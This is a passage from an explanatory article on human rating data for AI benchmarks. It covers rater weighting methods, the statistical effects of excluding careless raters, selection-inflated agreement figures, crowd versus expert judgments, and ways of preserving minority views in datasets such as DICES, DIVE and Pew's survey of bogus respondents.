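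Wullschleger and colleagues warn that people with valid minority views may receive low ability scores. A low score reduces their influence on every item, including those where the minority view is irrelevant. This can have much the same effect as exclusion and is harder to notice, because the published number of raters stays the same. For questions of taste, reporting the share of raters who chose each label is safer, as is fitting the model only to questions that have right answers.

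### From labels to rankings of AI systems

A benchmark usually turns its labels into a ranking, and a method that improves a few labels may leave the ranking unchanged. *STABLEVAL*, a method by Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, aims to produce rankings that depend less on which raters took part. It estimates error rates for each rater much as Dawid–Skene does, starting from majority vote. But it doesn't then choose the most probable label for each answer. It gives the answer partial credit:

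credit = sum over the labels of (probability of the label × value of the label)

In the vote that opened this section, the majority label gives the answer a score of 1 and the most probable Dawid–Skene label gives it 0. *STABLEVAL* gives it partial credit of 0.20 and averages the credit across a system's answers to get the system's score. Small changes in the pool of raters therefore change the score only slightly, whereas a majority label that depends on one vote can flip between 0 and 1.

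Bonagiri and colleagues compared the method with majority voting and with Dawid–Skene's most probable labels. They repeatedly drew random subsets of raters, re-ranked the systems and measured how much the rankings changed. The table shows the average standard deviation of a system's rank, in places, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | *STABLEVAL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
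| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in chatbot conversations | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS, accuracy of news summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

The best case for weighting is MT-Bench, where raters were unanimous on only 17% of the answers. *STABLEVAL* cut the variation by about a quarter compared with majority voting, and Dawid–Skene achieved more than half of that reduction. With all the raters included, *STABLEVAL* ranked the six models in the same order as majority voting, although it raised one model's score from 0.15 to 0.29. ConvAbuse and QAGS provide little evidence about ranking methods because each compared only two systems with clearly different scores.

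In simulations with known answers, the most probable Dawid–Skene labels gave more accurate system scores than *STABLEVAL*'s partial credit in every setting. When 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, the average squared error was 0.0035 for Dawid–Skene, 0.0055 for *STABLEVAL* and 0.0084 for majority voting. With only three labels per item, *STABLEVAL* did worse than majority voting (0.0057 against 0.0048). All three methods put at least 96.9% of the systems in the right order in every setting, so the choice of method affected the scores more than the rankings.

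*STABLEVAL* also reports a confidence interval for each system's score by resampling the items. It keeps each item's credit fixed during resampling, so the intervals reflect partial credit for doubtful answers but not the uncertainty in the raters' estimated error rates. They are therefore probably too narrow when each rater has rated only a few items.

The poor result on MSLR came from 39 summaries with two ratings each. When two raters disagree, you can't tell from their labels alone which is wrong, and there were too few summaries to learn much about either rater. A project of that size would gain more from a few extra ratings per summary than from a better way of weighting existing ones.

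## What does excluding raters do to the reliability of the data?

Excluding a careless rater removes noise but leaves fewer ratings to average, so the ground truth becomes more reliable only if the reduction in noise outweighs the loss of ratings. Agreement among the remaining raters is a poor guide to whether it does, because agreement can nearly double while the reliability of the averages barely changes.

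### When do fewer raters give a better average?

Suppose five raters score each item and a single rating has a reliability of 0.30. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the five ratings has a reliability of 0.68. An exclusion rule then removes two of the raters. If a single rating from the other three has a reliability of 0.45, their average has a reliability of 0.71, a small gain. If it is 0.40, their average has a reliability of 0.67, slightly lower than before the exclusion, even though the reliability of a single rating rose by a third.

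A rearranged version of the formula gives the break-even point:

R / (1 − R) = k × r / (1 − r)

As before, r is the reliability of one rating and R that of an average of k ratings. Excluding raters raises R only if k × r / (1 − r) increases. In the example, five raters with r = 0.30 give 5 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 2.14. Keeping three raters gives 2.45 if their r is 0.45, but 2.00 if it is 0.40. Three raters need an r of about 0.42 to match the original five.

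The table shows how reliable a single rating must become to make up for the lost ratings:

| Single-rating reliability before | Keeping 80% of ratings | Keeping 60% | Keeping 40% | Keeping 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

A rule that removes a fifth of the ratings pays off easily. One that keeps only a fifth has to find much better raters.

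The same trade-off applies to keeping one weak rater. If k raters make independent errors with variance s, the error of their average has variance s/k. Adding a rater with error variance v changes this to (ks + v) / (k + 1)², which is smaller if v is below (2 + 1/k) × s. With three careful raters, a fourth therefore improves the average unless the fourth's typical error is more than about 1.5 times that of the other three. In the invented ratings, the careful raters are typically off by 7 to 8.5 points. A fourth rater who was off by 10 would still improve the average, but D, who is off by 19, makes it worse. Exclusion rules help most when they remove raters like D and keep those who are only slightly sloppy.

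A project can also recruit replacements. Five raters at 0.45 would give an average with a reliability of 0.80. But if only 60% of recruits pass, the project pays about 8.3 people for every five it keeps, and averaging all 8.3 at the original 0.30 would have given 0.78. If the five it keeps reach only 0.40, their average has a reliability of 0.77. The break-even point is the same as before because the project has still paid for the ratings it threw away.

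Screening people before the main task avoids most of that cost. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge text summaries. They put the cost per rater at $27 when they gave workers short tests first, and $175 when they hired 276 workers for the full task and filtered them afterwards.

### How can a filter create agreement?

Suppose two raters label items as acceptable or not by flipping coins, and the project keeps only the batches of four items on which they match at least three times. Out of 16 batches, they will on average match on three items in four batches and on all four items in one. Agreement in the kept batches therefore averages (4 × 75% + 100%) / 5 = 80%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The labels are still random, and the same two raters would match on only half the items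 in a new batch, on average.

Selection also inflates genuine agreement. If two raters really agree on 70% of items, the same rule raises the figure to 84%. If the two labels are equally common, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.68.

Larger batches make it harder to pass by chance. With 20 items and the same 75% agreement requirement, only 2% of the coin-flippers' batches pass. But a project that can choose which raters to keep has more chances to find raters who agree by luck. If five people flip coins on four items, at least one pair will match on three or more items 98.5% of the time. With 20 items, at least one pair reaches 75% agreement about one time in five.

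Excluding raters inflates agreement when the exclusion rule uses the same ratings that agreement is calculated from. Rules based on leave-one-out agreement, a cut-off on alpha, or trust scores from MACE, a model that separates knowing from guessing, all have this problem. They may still remove the right people, but the agreement measured afterwards can't show whether they did. Rules based on speed or checkpoint questions mostly avoid the problem, provided the checkpoint questions are left out of the agreement calculation.

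### The virtual try-on ratings

*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of rule for a large dataset of ratings of images in which an AI model dresses a person in a chosen garment. Crowdworkers completed questionnaires of 50 tasks, judging each image natural, slightly unnatural but acceptable, or unnatural.

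The team first dropped raters who failed five dummy tasks with obvious answers, gave the same answer to more than 80% of the tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. It then dropped whole questionnaires with an alpha of 0.4 or less.

| Stage | Ratings left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 1,149,144 | 100% |
| After dropping raters | 480,412 | 42% |
| After dropping questionnaires | 431,800 | 38% |

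Mean alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Some of this gain is surely real. The dummy tasks test attention and don't depend on how a rater judged the real images, so removing people who failed them should improve the remaining data. The limit on identical answers also doesn't compare raters with one another, though it could exclude a careful person whose questionnaire happened to contain mostly good images.

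The majority rule is different because it keeps raters who agree with the majority, and alpha then measures how much the remaining raters agree. The rule is fairly lenient, since a rater needs to match the majority on only 40% of the tasks. Someone who picks at random among three answers will match about a third of the time and has roughly a one-in-five chance of passing. The rule probably removed many people who clicked at random, along with some who saw the images differently.

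Dropping questionnaires with an alpha below 0.4 selects on alpha itself. It may also have removed careful work, because alpha is low when the images in a questionnaire are similar in quality or hard to judge. The effect on mean alpha was probably small. If the discarded questionnaires averaged 0.3, dropping them raised the mean only from about 0.525 to 0.550. The 0.550 may describe the data before this step, because the paper reports that 94.5% of the retained questionnaires have an alpha above 0.4, when the rule should have left none below it.

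The paper doesn't give alpha after each rule, so readers can't tell exactly how much of the rise is real improvement and how much is selection. The break-even rule does show how much of it must be real for the exclusions to break even. The final dataset has about 6.9 ratings per image. Dropping raters left 42% of the ratings, so if it affected all images equally, each had about 16 before. If we take mean alpha as a rough estimate of the reliability of one rating, an average of 16 ratings at 0.286 has a reliability of 0.87, and an average of 6.9 ratings at 0.550 has a reliability of 0.89.

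Even if the whole rise in alpha were real, the averaged scores would be only slightly more reliable than before, because alpha had to reach about 0.49 to make up for the lost ratings. If selection produced more than about a quarter of the rise, the filtered averages are less reliable than the unfiltered ones.

Another figure from the paper suggests that the two are close. Hirakawa and colleagues repeatedly split the remaining raters of the test images into two groups and found that the groups' average scores correlated at 0.76. With about 3.4 ratings per image in each group, a single-rating reliability of 0.55 would predict a correlation of 0.81, while the observed correlation implies a reliability of about 0.48. Uneven groups could explain some of the difference. This test doesn't remove the effect of selection either, because both groups contain only people who passed the filters.

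The filters may have been worthwhile for other reasons. For example, if many of the excluded raters always clicked "natural", keeping them would have made every model look better than it is.

### Removing raters until they agree

In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed raters until agreement among the rest reached a set threshold. Their dataset tests whether AI models can work out from a tweet how long its author will stay in the city where it was posted. Each tweet got five ratings from crowdworkers, who chose between less than a day, 1 to 30 days, more than 30 days and "cannot determine". For each batch, the team estimated every rater's MACE trust score, deleted all the ratings from the lowest-scoring rater and recomputed alpha, a measure of agreement, repeating the process until alpha was at least 0.6.

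The final average was 0.68, but the procedure stops only at 0.6 or above, so it was bound to produce a figure in that range wherever it found enough people who agreed. The team says it discarded about 30% of the ratings because raters failed sanity checks or seemed to click at random. But the average tweet ended up with 2.5 of its five ratings, so the total loss was closer to half.

A comparison with AI labels gives reason to doubt the human labels. The team also had six AI models label the tweets, dropped the two that agreed least with the other models, and combined the labels from the remaining four. The combined human and AI labels matched on only 36% of the tweets. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would produce about 46% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is −0.17. On 32% of the tweets, the human label was a stay of less than a day and the AI label was a stay of more than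 30 days.

The people and the models each agreed fairly well among themselves, but at least one group was often wrong. The team found that both groups made the same kinds of mistake, such as answering about the church or airport in the tweet instead of the city. Where one group had clearly made such a mistake, the team used the other group's label, and discarded tweets that were truly unclear. The final labels may well be better as a result, but the 0.68 was calculated from an earlier set of labels made by people alone.

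### Do exclusions change the results?

Several studies have reported results with and without the excluded raters, and the main conclusions mostly held. *Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) ranked chatbots by having them talk to one another and asking crowdworkers whether each speaker was a person or a bot. Because the right answers are known, the team could score every rater's accuracy, which averaged 63%, 69% and 77% on the three sets of conversations.

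Removing every rater who scored below 75% left the rankings unchanged, though the differences between bots became less statistically significant because this also removed so many conversations. This was a severe test, since the cut-off was above the average score on two of the three sets. But the bots' win rates were also far apart, ranging from 16% to 79% on one set, and a ranking with gaps that wide should hold even after many raters are removed.

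Accuracy is also an awkward way to choose raters here, because a bot wins by fooling people. On the set with the strongest bots, 23% of raters scored below 50%. Deriu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the bots, so a low score didn't necessarily mean a rater was careless.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) tested a new metric for rerankers, the programs that put search results in order. In the study, 46 paid contractors, each with a degree in the relevant subject, graded documents found by pairs of rerankers. The new metric favoured the reranker that the raters preferred in 72.4% of the 185 cases where only one of the new and old metrics did. The study excluded one further rater, and adding back that person's 14 reviews changed the figure to 72.3%.

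The excluded reviews were under 2% of the total, so removing them was unlikely to change much. A separate team handled the raters and could exclude them only for reasons that didn't involve either metric, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with other raters. The attention check was an off-topic document that both metrics already scored as irrelevant, so throwing out a review that failed it couldn't favour either metric. When Schmidt and colleagues left out each remaining rater in turn, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single rater had much influence on it.

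Excluding raters can change the size of an effect more than its direction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, asked 60 crowdworkers to compare images from two systems. One system gave an image generator the original descriptions, and the other scrambled the words first. Workers estimated the chance that the first system was better and, separately, the chance that the second was. The two numbers should add up to 100%, and the team excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110% on any of four comparisons. This rule and some simpler ones left 29 of the 60 workers.

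Both groups preferred the system with unscrambled descriptions, but the preference was stronger after the exclusions. The larger effect could be real, because people who misunderstand percentages add noise. The exclusion rule also doesn't depend on which system a person prefers, so it is unlikely to have favoured one side. The reported improvement in consistency between the two estimates is largely automatic, because the team removed people for giving inconsistent estimates.

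### Do high-agreement raters match experts?

Zhang and colleagues began with 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers who had approval rates of at least 99%. In the first test, the workers judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the source, and the team compared their answers with its own. Sixty-two failed an attention check. Only 26 passed with few or no mistakes, and 12 of those completed a longer task of rating 40 summaries.

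Eight of the 12 then finished a new task, scoring how much information one summary shared with another. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 ordinary workers. The team had selected the eight on earlier tasks, so luck in the selection can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the tests found people who would also agree on new items.

The team also tried to rescue the ordinary workers' ratings by keeping only people with high MACE trust scores:

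| Minimum trust score | Workers kept | Tasks with any ratings left | Raters per task | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 2.4 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 1.9 | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 1.2 | 0.754 |

The strictest cut-off gives the best alpha but leaves 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings. Even the most lenient one may have done little to make the averaged ratings more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the 2.4 raters it keeps per task, at an alpha of 0.380, has a reliability of about 0.60, and the average of all 20 original raters, at 0.080, has about 0.64. The 0.64 is probably too high, since medians of five ordinary workers reached an alpha of only 0.19, while the formula predicts 0.30 for averages of five. The 0.60 is probably too high as well, because the same ratings were used to choose which raters to keep.

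To test whether agreement meant accuracy, the team compared the crowd's scores with experts' scores on 50 questions. The correlation was 0.03 for workers who had passed the tests, 0.10 for those kept by MACE and 0.08 for workers from a commercial recruiting service. The intervals were very wide (−0.61 to 0.65 for the first group), so the real correlations could have been fairly strong or even negative. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately, with an alpha of 0.52. The comparison therefore did not show that workers who agreed well with one another also agreed with experts.

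Machine translation offers better evidence on what expertise adds. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) had two professional translators and three language technology researchers rank a human translation against two machine translations. Both groups ranked the human translation first, but the researchers saw a much smaller gap, and their preference for the human translation over the better machine translation wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.13 against 0.25 for the professionals.

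Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found larger disagreements. They took translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation, whose organisers had already removed untrustworthy raters, and had professional translators mark every error. They also collected seven-point ratings from crowdworkers and from a separate group of professionals. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, calculated from the published ranks, between each method's ranking and the ranking from the marked errors.

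| Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters after quality control, standardised scores | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowdworkers, seven-point scale | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professionals, seven-point scale | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The two groups of professionals produced nearly the same rankings even though one marked errors and the other only gave scores, so the choice of scale is unlikely to explain the crowd's poor result for Chinese. The WMT figures are harder to interpret. WMT's Chinese-to-English raters were crowdworkers who compared each translation with a reference translation, not with the Chinese text, while its English-to-German raters were researchers and translators. WMT also covered only part of the text for each system, and after quality control it averaged fewer than one rating per passage.

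Much of the disagreement was about human translations. One of them came last of nine in WMT's Chinese-to-English ranking, but the professionals ranked it above every machine. Without it, WMT's correlation with the marked errors rises from 0.00 to 0.29. For German, WMT's raters ranked a deliberately free paraphrase last of ten, and the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If so, excluding careless raters wouldn't have helped, because a careful rater can share that preference.

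### Keeping the figures interpretable

A project should fix its exclusion rules before anyone sees the results. Zhang and colleagues' three cut-offs gave alphas from 0.38 to 0.75 on the same ratings, so a team that chose among them afterwards could report whichever alpha it preferred. The rules should also say what happens to items that lose most of their raters. Where possible, someone who doesn't know how each decision would affect the results should apply the rules, as in the reranker study.

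Fixing the rule isn't enough if the rule itself selects for agreement. The duration study could have settled on its target of 0.6 months in advance, and the figure would still have been inflated. The remedy is to measure agreement on ratings that played no part in the exclusions:

1. Split each rater's items at random into two halves.
2. Apply the exclusion rule using only the first half.
3. Measure the remaining raters' agreement on the second half.
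4. Swap the halves, repeat and average the two results.

For the two coin-flippers, this gives agreement of about 50% and a kappa of about 0, however strict the rule. A project that drops whole questionnaires should instead split the raters into two groups, using one group's ratings to decide which questionnaires to keep and the other's to measure agreement. Each decision will be wrong more often because it uses only half the data. The project can still apply the rule to all its ratings when it builds the final dataset, and the held-out figure will be a slightly conservative estimate of that dataset's agreement.

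A habit that the remaining raters share won't show up in held-out agreement or in leave-one-out agreement, so the project still needs expert ratings. It needs enough of them to get narrower intervals than those around the summary workers' correlations.

Finally, the project should publish its results with and without the exclusions, as NTIA's guidance for video studies advises, and report how many ratings each rule removed. The comparison should cover alpha, the reliability of the averages, and the benchmark's intended output, such as a ranking of systems. If the two rankings match, readers need not worry about the exclusions' effect on the ranking. If they differ, the project needs more ratings or expert judgments of the systems that changed places.

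## Do exclusion rules remove honest raters along with careless ones?

Some exclusion rules remove honest raters, especially rules that treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness. How much this matters depends on the task, because disagreement can be a mistake or a difference of opinion.

### Is disagreement an error or information?

On the traditional view, each item has one right answer, so when two raters differ, at least one is wrong. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes a livestock competition where people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The spread of the guesses gave no useful information about the ox, so it was right to average it out. Another argument for this view is practical: a project that keeps every rating also keeps the careless ones.

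Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus was about treatment, but workers disagreed about a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The disagreement shows that the second sentence is vague, so a benchmark could give it less weight. Aroyo and Welty add that disagreement can also come from badly defined categories or a careless worker. They warn that longer guidelines may raise agreement only by forcing people into choices they don't believe in.

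They also claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", which goes too far, since the ox's weight did not depend on anyone's opinion. Their examples support only the weaker claim that some questions have several reasonable answers. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) defends a version of that claim, attributing genuine variation to disagreement, subjectivity and items with more than one plausible answer. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, argue that researchers still treat such variation as technical noise.

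The traditional view fits questions that someone could settle without asking more raters, such as how many flowers an image contains or whether a translation leaves out a sentence. The other view fits questions about people's own reactions, such as which answer they prefer or whether a joke offends them. Low agreement is normal on these questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites kappas of 0.27 for a well-known set of emotion labels and 0.46 for a set of hate speech labels. When an item is ambiguous, disagreement between raters provides information about the item.

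Removing disagreement can also change what a benchmark tests. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) collected human scores for explanations of an AI system's predictions and dropped every explanation whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25. That rule keeps an explanation scored 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 but drops one scored 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5, although both average 3.6. The remaining averages are easier to trust, but the test no longer covers the explanations people disagree about most.

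A project can value disagreement and still exclude some raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, wanted to record different views of whether a chatbot's conversations are safe. For one of their two sets, they had 123 people in the United States judge all 350 conversations, while most projects use three to five raters per item. They describe the differences between raters as diversity and don't assume they are bias. They still dropped 19 people for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Experts had classed over 40% of the conversations as harmless and the rest as anything from debatable to extreme, so it seems unlikely that someone who gave all 350 the same label was answering sincerely.

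### What do agreement filters remove?

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, used those 19 people to test filters based only on a person's ratings. They compared three ways of scoring raters: average kappa with the others, the trust score from MACE, and CrowdTruth, a set of measures that grew out of Aroyo and Welty's work. They removed the lowest-scoring raters a few at a time and checked whether these were the people the original team had dropped.

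A filter that removed nobody would classify 85% of the DICES raters correctly, because 104 of the 123 were genuine. Kappa and MACE beat 85% only when they removed under a tenth of the raters, and they did best when they removed 2% to 4%, or at most five people. CrowdTruth quickly fell below 85% as it removed more raters. The team also tested the filters on a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers' opinions about their work, in which the survey's creators had marked 40 workers as spammers. No filter did better on this survey than removing nobody.

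Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of the raters, each item's average rating also moved further from the average among genuine raters. The filters usually reduced the variety of answers too, which suggests they were removing people with unusual opinions.

Part of the problem is that the filters are designed to catch careless raters who answer at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always answers "no" gets a kappa of zero, while a careful rater with the opposite view to the majority can score below zero, so a filter that starts from the lowest score removes the careful rater first.

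The finding about fixed answers is weaker than it looks because the DICES team had used identical answers as one reason for dropping people. Fleisig and colleagues also had only two datasets and acknowledge that the original teams may have misjudged some raters. The evidence still gives projects on subjective topics reason to be cautious about removing a tenth of their raters for disagreeing.

### How does each rule treat a consistent minority?

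Suppose two more people, F and G, score the six invented answers. Both are careful, but they like brief answers, while A, B and C like detailed ones. F's scores are 40, 30, 80, 70, 50 and 20, and G's are 50, 20, 70, 80, 40 and 20. When F scores the answers again, the scores are 45, 30, 75, 70, 55 and 20.

| Measure | D, careless | F, careful but in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the average of A, B and C | 0.11 | 0.08 |
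| Correlation between the rater's own first and second scores | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Highest correlation with any one other rater | 0.16 | 0.92 |

Leave-one-out agreement, which compares each rater with the rest, would exclude F before D. Repeated items easily distinguish the two, because F rates them consistently and D doesn't. Searching for a like-minded rater also distinguishes them, because F agrees closely with G, while D agrees with nobody.

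Aroyo and Welty recommend labeling workers low quality only if they keep disagreeing with the crowd and also don't generally agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned many of them. The CrowdTruth score that Fleisig and colleagues tested is stricter. It multiplies a worker's agreement with the crowd by their agreement with other workers, so a low value on either one lowers the score, and agreeing with a single other worker can do little to raise it. Aroyo and Welty's rule can miss careless workers, however, because two people who click "no" throughout always agree with each other.

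F is as likely as the majority to pass checkpoint questions that test only whether a person read the item. F would pick a named option when told to, and would give a lower rating to a copy of the item with random words in it. F could fail only checks that depend on a judgment of taste or harm.

It is often hard to tell a careless rater from an honest one who disagrees. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the TikTok team excluded one person for low agreement who had passed the attention checks. That person may have been careless between checks, or may have had a stricter or looser idea of what counts as a negative comment. Having the person label a few comments twice would have helped the team decide.

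### The Pew study of bogus survey respondents

The fullest recent test of exclusion rules comes from opinion polling. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up online to take surveys for rewards. The survey ran just after the 2024 presidential election. Pew let everyone finish it, then worked out what three screening methods would have done to the results:

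- **Trap questions** asked about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim, such as using a made-up social network called Fizzypress or having visited the International Space Station. One "yes" was enough to flag a person.
- **Automated prescreening** by a commercial service looked for inattention, a habit of saying yes, poor written answers and technical signs of fraud.
- **Voter-file matching** kept only people who gave a name and address that Pew could find in a national database of voters.

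Pew couldn't know which respondents were bogus, so it judged each method by signs of careless answering. One sign was the order effect, which is how many more people choose an answer when it is listed first than when it is listed last. Attentive people should choose the same answer either way.

| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
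| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average order effect, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's reported lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Trap questions improved the answers about as much as prescreening did and removed far fewer people. Voter-file matching removed the most people, most of them valid respondents, and left the data worse than before. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their contact details, and Pew matched 73% of those. The people who refused showed fewer signs of bogus answering, and many may simply have cared about their privacy. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. On a question about undocumented immigrants, the order effect was 2 points among those who refused and 9 points in the whole sample. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter, though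 perhaps not their own.

Removing bogus respondents can make a survey less accurate, as happened with the election question. Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. Every screening method moved the estimates further from the actual result. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus respondents had masked this because they disproportionately said they had voted for Trump.

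Bogus respondents may simply have been naming the winner. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, people who said yes to almost everything claimed by wide margins to have voted for Joe Biden. Keeping such respondents doesn't fix a biased sample, because their errors offset the bias only by luck. A rating project could have the same problem if careless raters who call every image "natural" happened to balance a pool of unusually harsh raters. Excluding the careless raters would expose the harshness, and the project would then need to fix its recruitment.

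The study's participants were answering survey questions about themselves, which is a different task from judging a hundred translations. Its exact rates therefore don't carry over to rating projects, but it supports the general point that a screen can remove many people without improving the data.

### Why did the flags cluster among young and Hispanic respondents?

Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Both methods were also especially likely to flag people who gave their age as 18 to 29. Pew knew people's age and ethnicity only from their answers to the same survey, which careless respondents may have misreported, so these gaps don't establish that the groups themselves answer carelessly.

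Researchers are keen to recruit young and Hispanic people, so bogus respondents can get into more paid surveys by claiming to be young or Hispanic. The survey asked a yes/no question about Hispanic origin, and bogus respondents tend to answer yes to such questions. The birth-year menu may also have contributed. It began at 2006 and ran backwards, so anyone who picked a year near the top counted as a young adult.

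Suppose 900 sincere people and 100 bogus ones take a survey. Ninety of the sincere people are Hispanic, and 50 of the bogus ones say they are. A perfect screen would flag 50 of the 140 people who say they are Hispanic (36%) and 50 of the other 860 (6%), without flagging any sincere Hispanic people. Earlier Pew data fit this explanation. In a 2023 study, 19% of Hispanic respondents in online opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% of respondents in panels that Pew and others had recruited by random sampling.

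A rating project that compares exclusion rates between groups needs to allow for the same problem. Demographic details the platform collected long before the task are better evidence than answers given during it, although people may also have lied to the platform.

### Do honest raters from some groups get excluded more often?

Even when some claims are false, a rule can still remove some honest people more often than others. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by an American survey organisation, warns that aggressive screening can exclude people who have little experience with computers, an unstable internet connection or unusual ways of answering. It also cites mental health researchers who worry about losing people prone to lapses of attention. In a study of depression or attention disorders, such a rule could remove the people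 the researchers want to study.

There is less direct evidence from rating projects. DICES aimed for 120 raters, with 40 in each of three age groups. The 104 who remained after exclusions included 49 from Generation Z, the youngest group, but only 28 millennials and 27 older people. Uneven recruitment could have caused this imbalance as easily as exclusion. Either way, a simple average of the ratings gives the youngest group almost half the weight.

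### How two projects tried to keep diverse views

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They defined 30 groups by gender, age and ethnicity and recruited 23 to 25 people from each on Prolific. Each rater scored about 50 images for harm, plus five harmless ones, such as a photo of a dog, as attention checks.

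The team first marked 20 people as low quality for completing too few items or too few of the checks. Software then flagged others for poor results on the checks, finishing in under 20 minutes, writing fewer than two comments, answering inconsistently, or choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times. The last rule was meant to catch people who might pass the harmless checks by calling everything harmless.

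When a rater was flagged, a reviewer read their answers and comments and decided whether to keep them. Reviewers could accept a failed check if the rater had answered "unsure" or given a reason. Formulaic scores, nonsensical reasons, and finishing many items within 10 to 15 seconds each counted against the rater. The main results include 637 of the roughly 690 to 750 people recruited.

This review matters because honest raters could easily receive some of the flags. The comments were optional, so a careful rater could be flagged for skipping them. The "not harmful" flag would probably apply to more men than women and more white raters than Black raters, even if everyone were equally careful. On a scale from 0 to 4 for harm to themselves, men averaged 0.85 and women 1.08, while white raters averaged 0.77 and Black raters 1.20. Automatic exclusion at that threshold would have raised the average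 harm score. Reviewers can be biased too, but they can read a rater's reasons.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a much larger dataset from Meta. 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made over 233,000 choices between chatbot responses. They were told to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value.

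The attention tests for this project did not depend on taste. For example, one prompt asked for a school science essay, and only one of the four responses was an essay, while the others were about a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two or more of these tests during training had to leave. Raters also explained some of their choices in writing, and auditors judged the quality of the explanations, not the choices. During the main phase, two or more poor explanations were enough for removal. In all, the team removed over 350 people who had failed several checks.

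Judging raters by their written reasons protects a dissenter who can explain an unusual choice, but it favours people who write well. Raters had to write every explanation in English so that the vendor could audit it, even when they were judging responses in Hindi or Italian. A thoughtful rater with limited English could therefore look careless. The project had already screened for some English, and the team acknowledges that the data may not represent regions where people don't speak it.

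The project also lost people without excluding them. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call, and many of their ratings came in late or incomplete. In India, 69% of the raters were men. The team ran a second round of recruitment aimed at underrepresented groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 people whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity was within 10 percentage points of its targets. Such a subset restores a group's share of the pool but not the views of members who left, if those differed from the views of members who stayed.

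### Ways to keep dissent in the data

Instead of comparing every rater with the whole pool, Rastogi and colleagues measure agreement within groups. They divide the agreement among a group's members by the members' agreement with everyone else. If members agree with one another at 0.30 and with outsiders at 0.24, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the group shares a view of its own. If a group stood out only because its members clicked carelessly, they would not agree with one another either, and the ratio would stay near 1.

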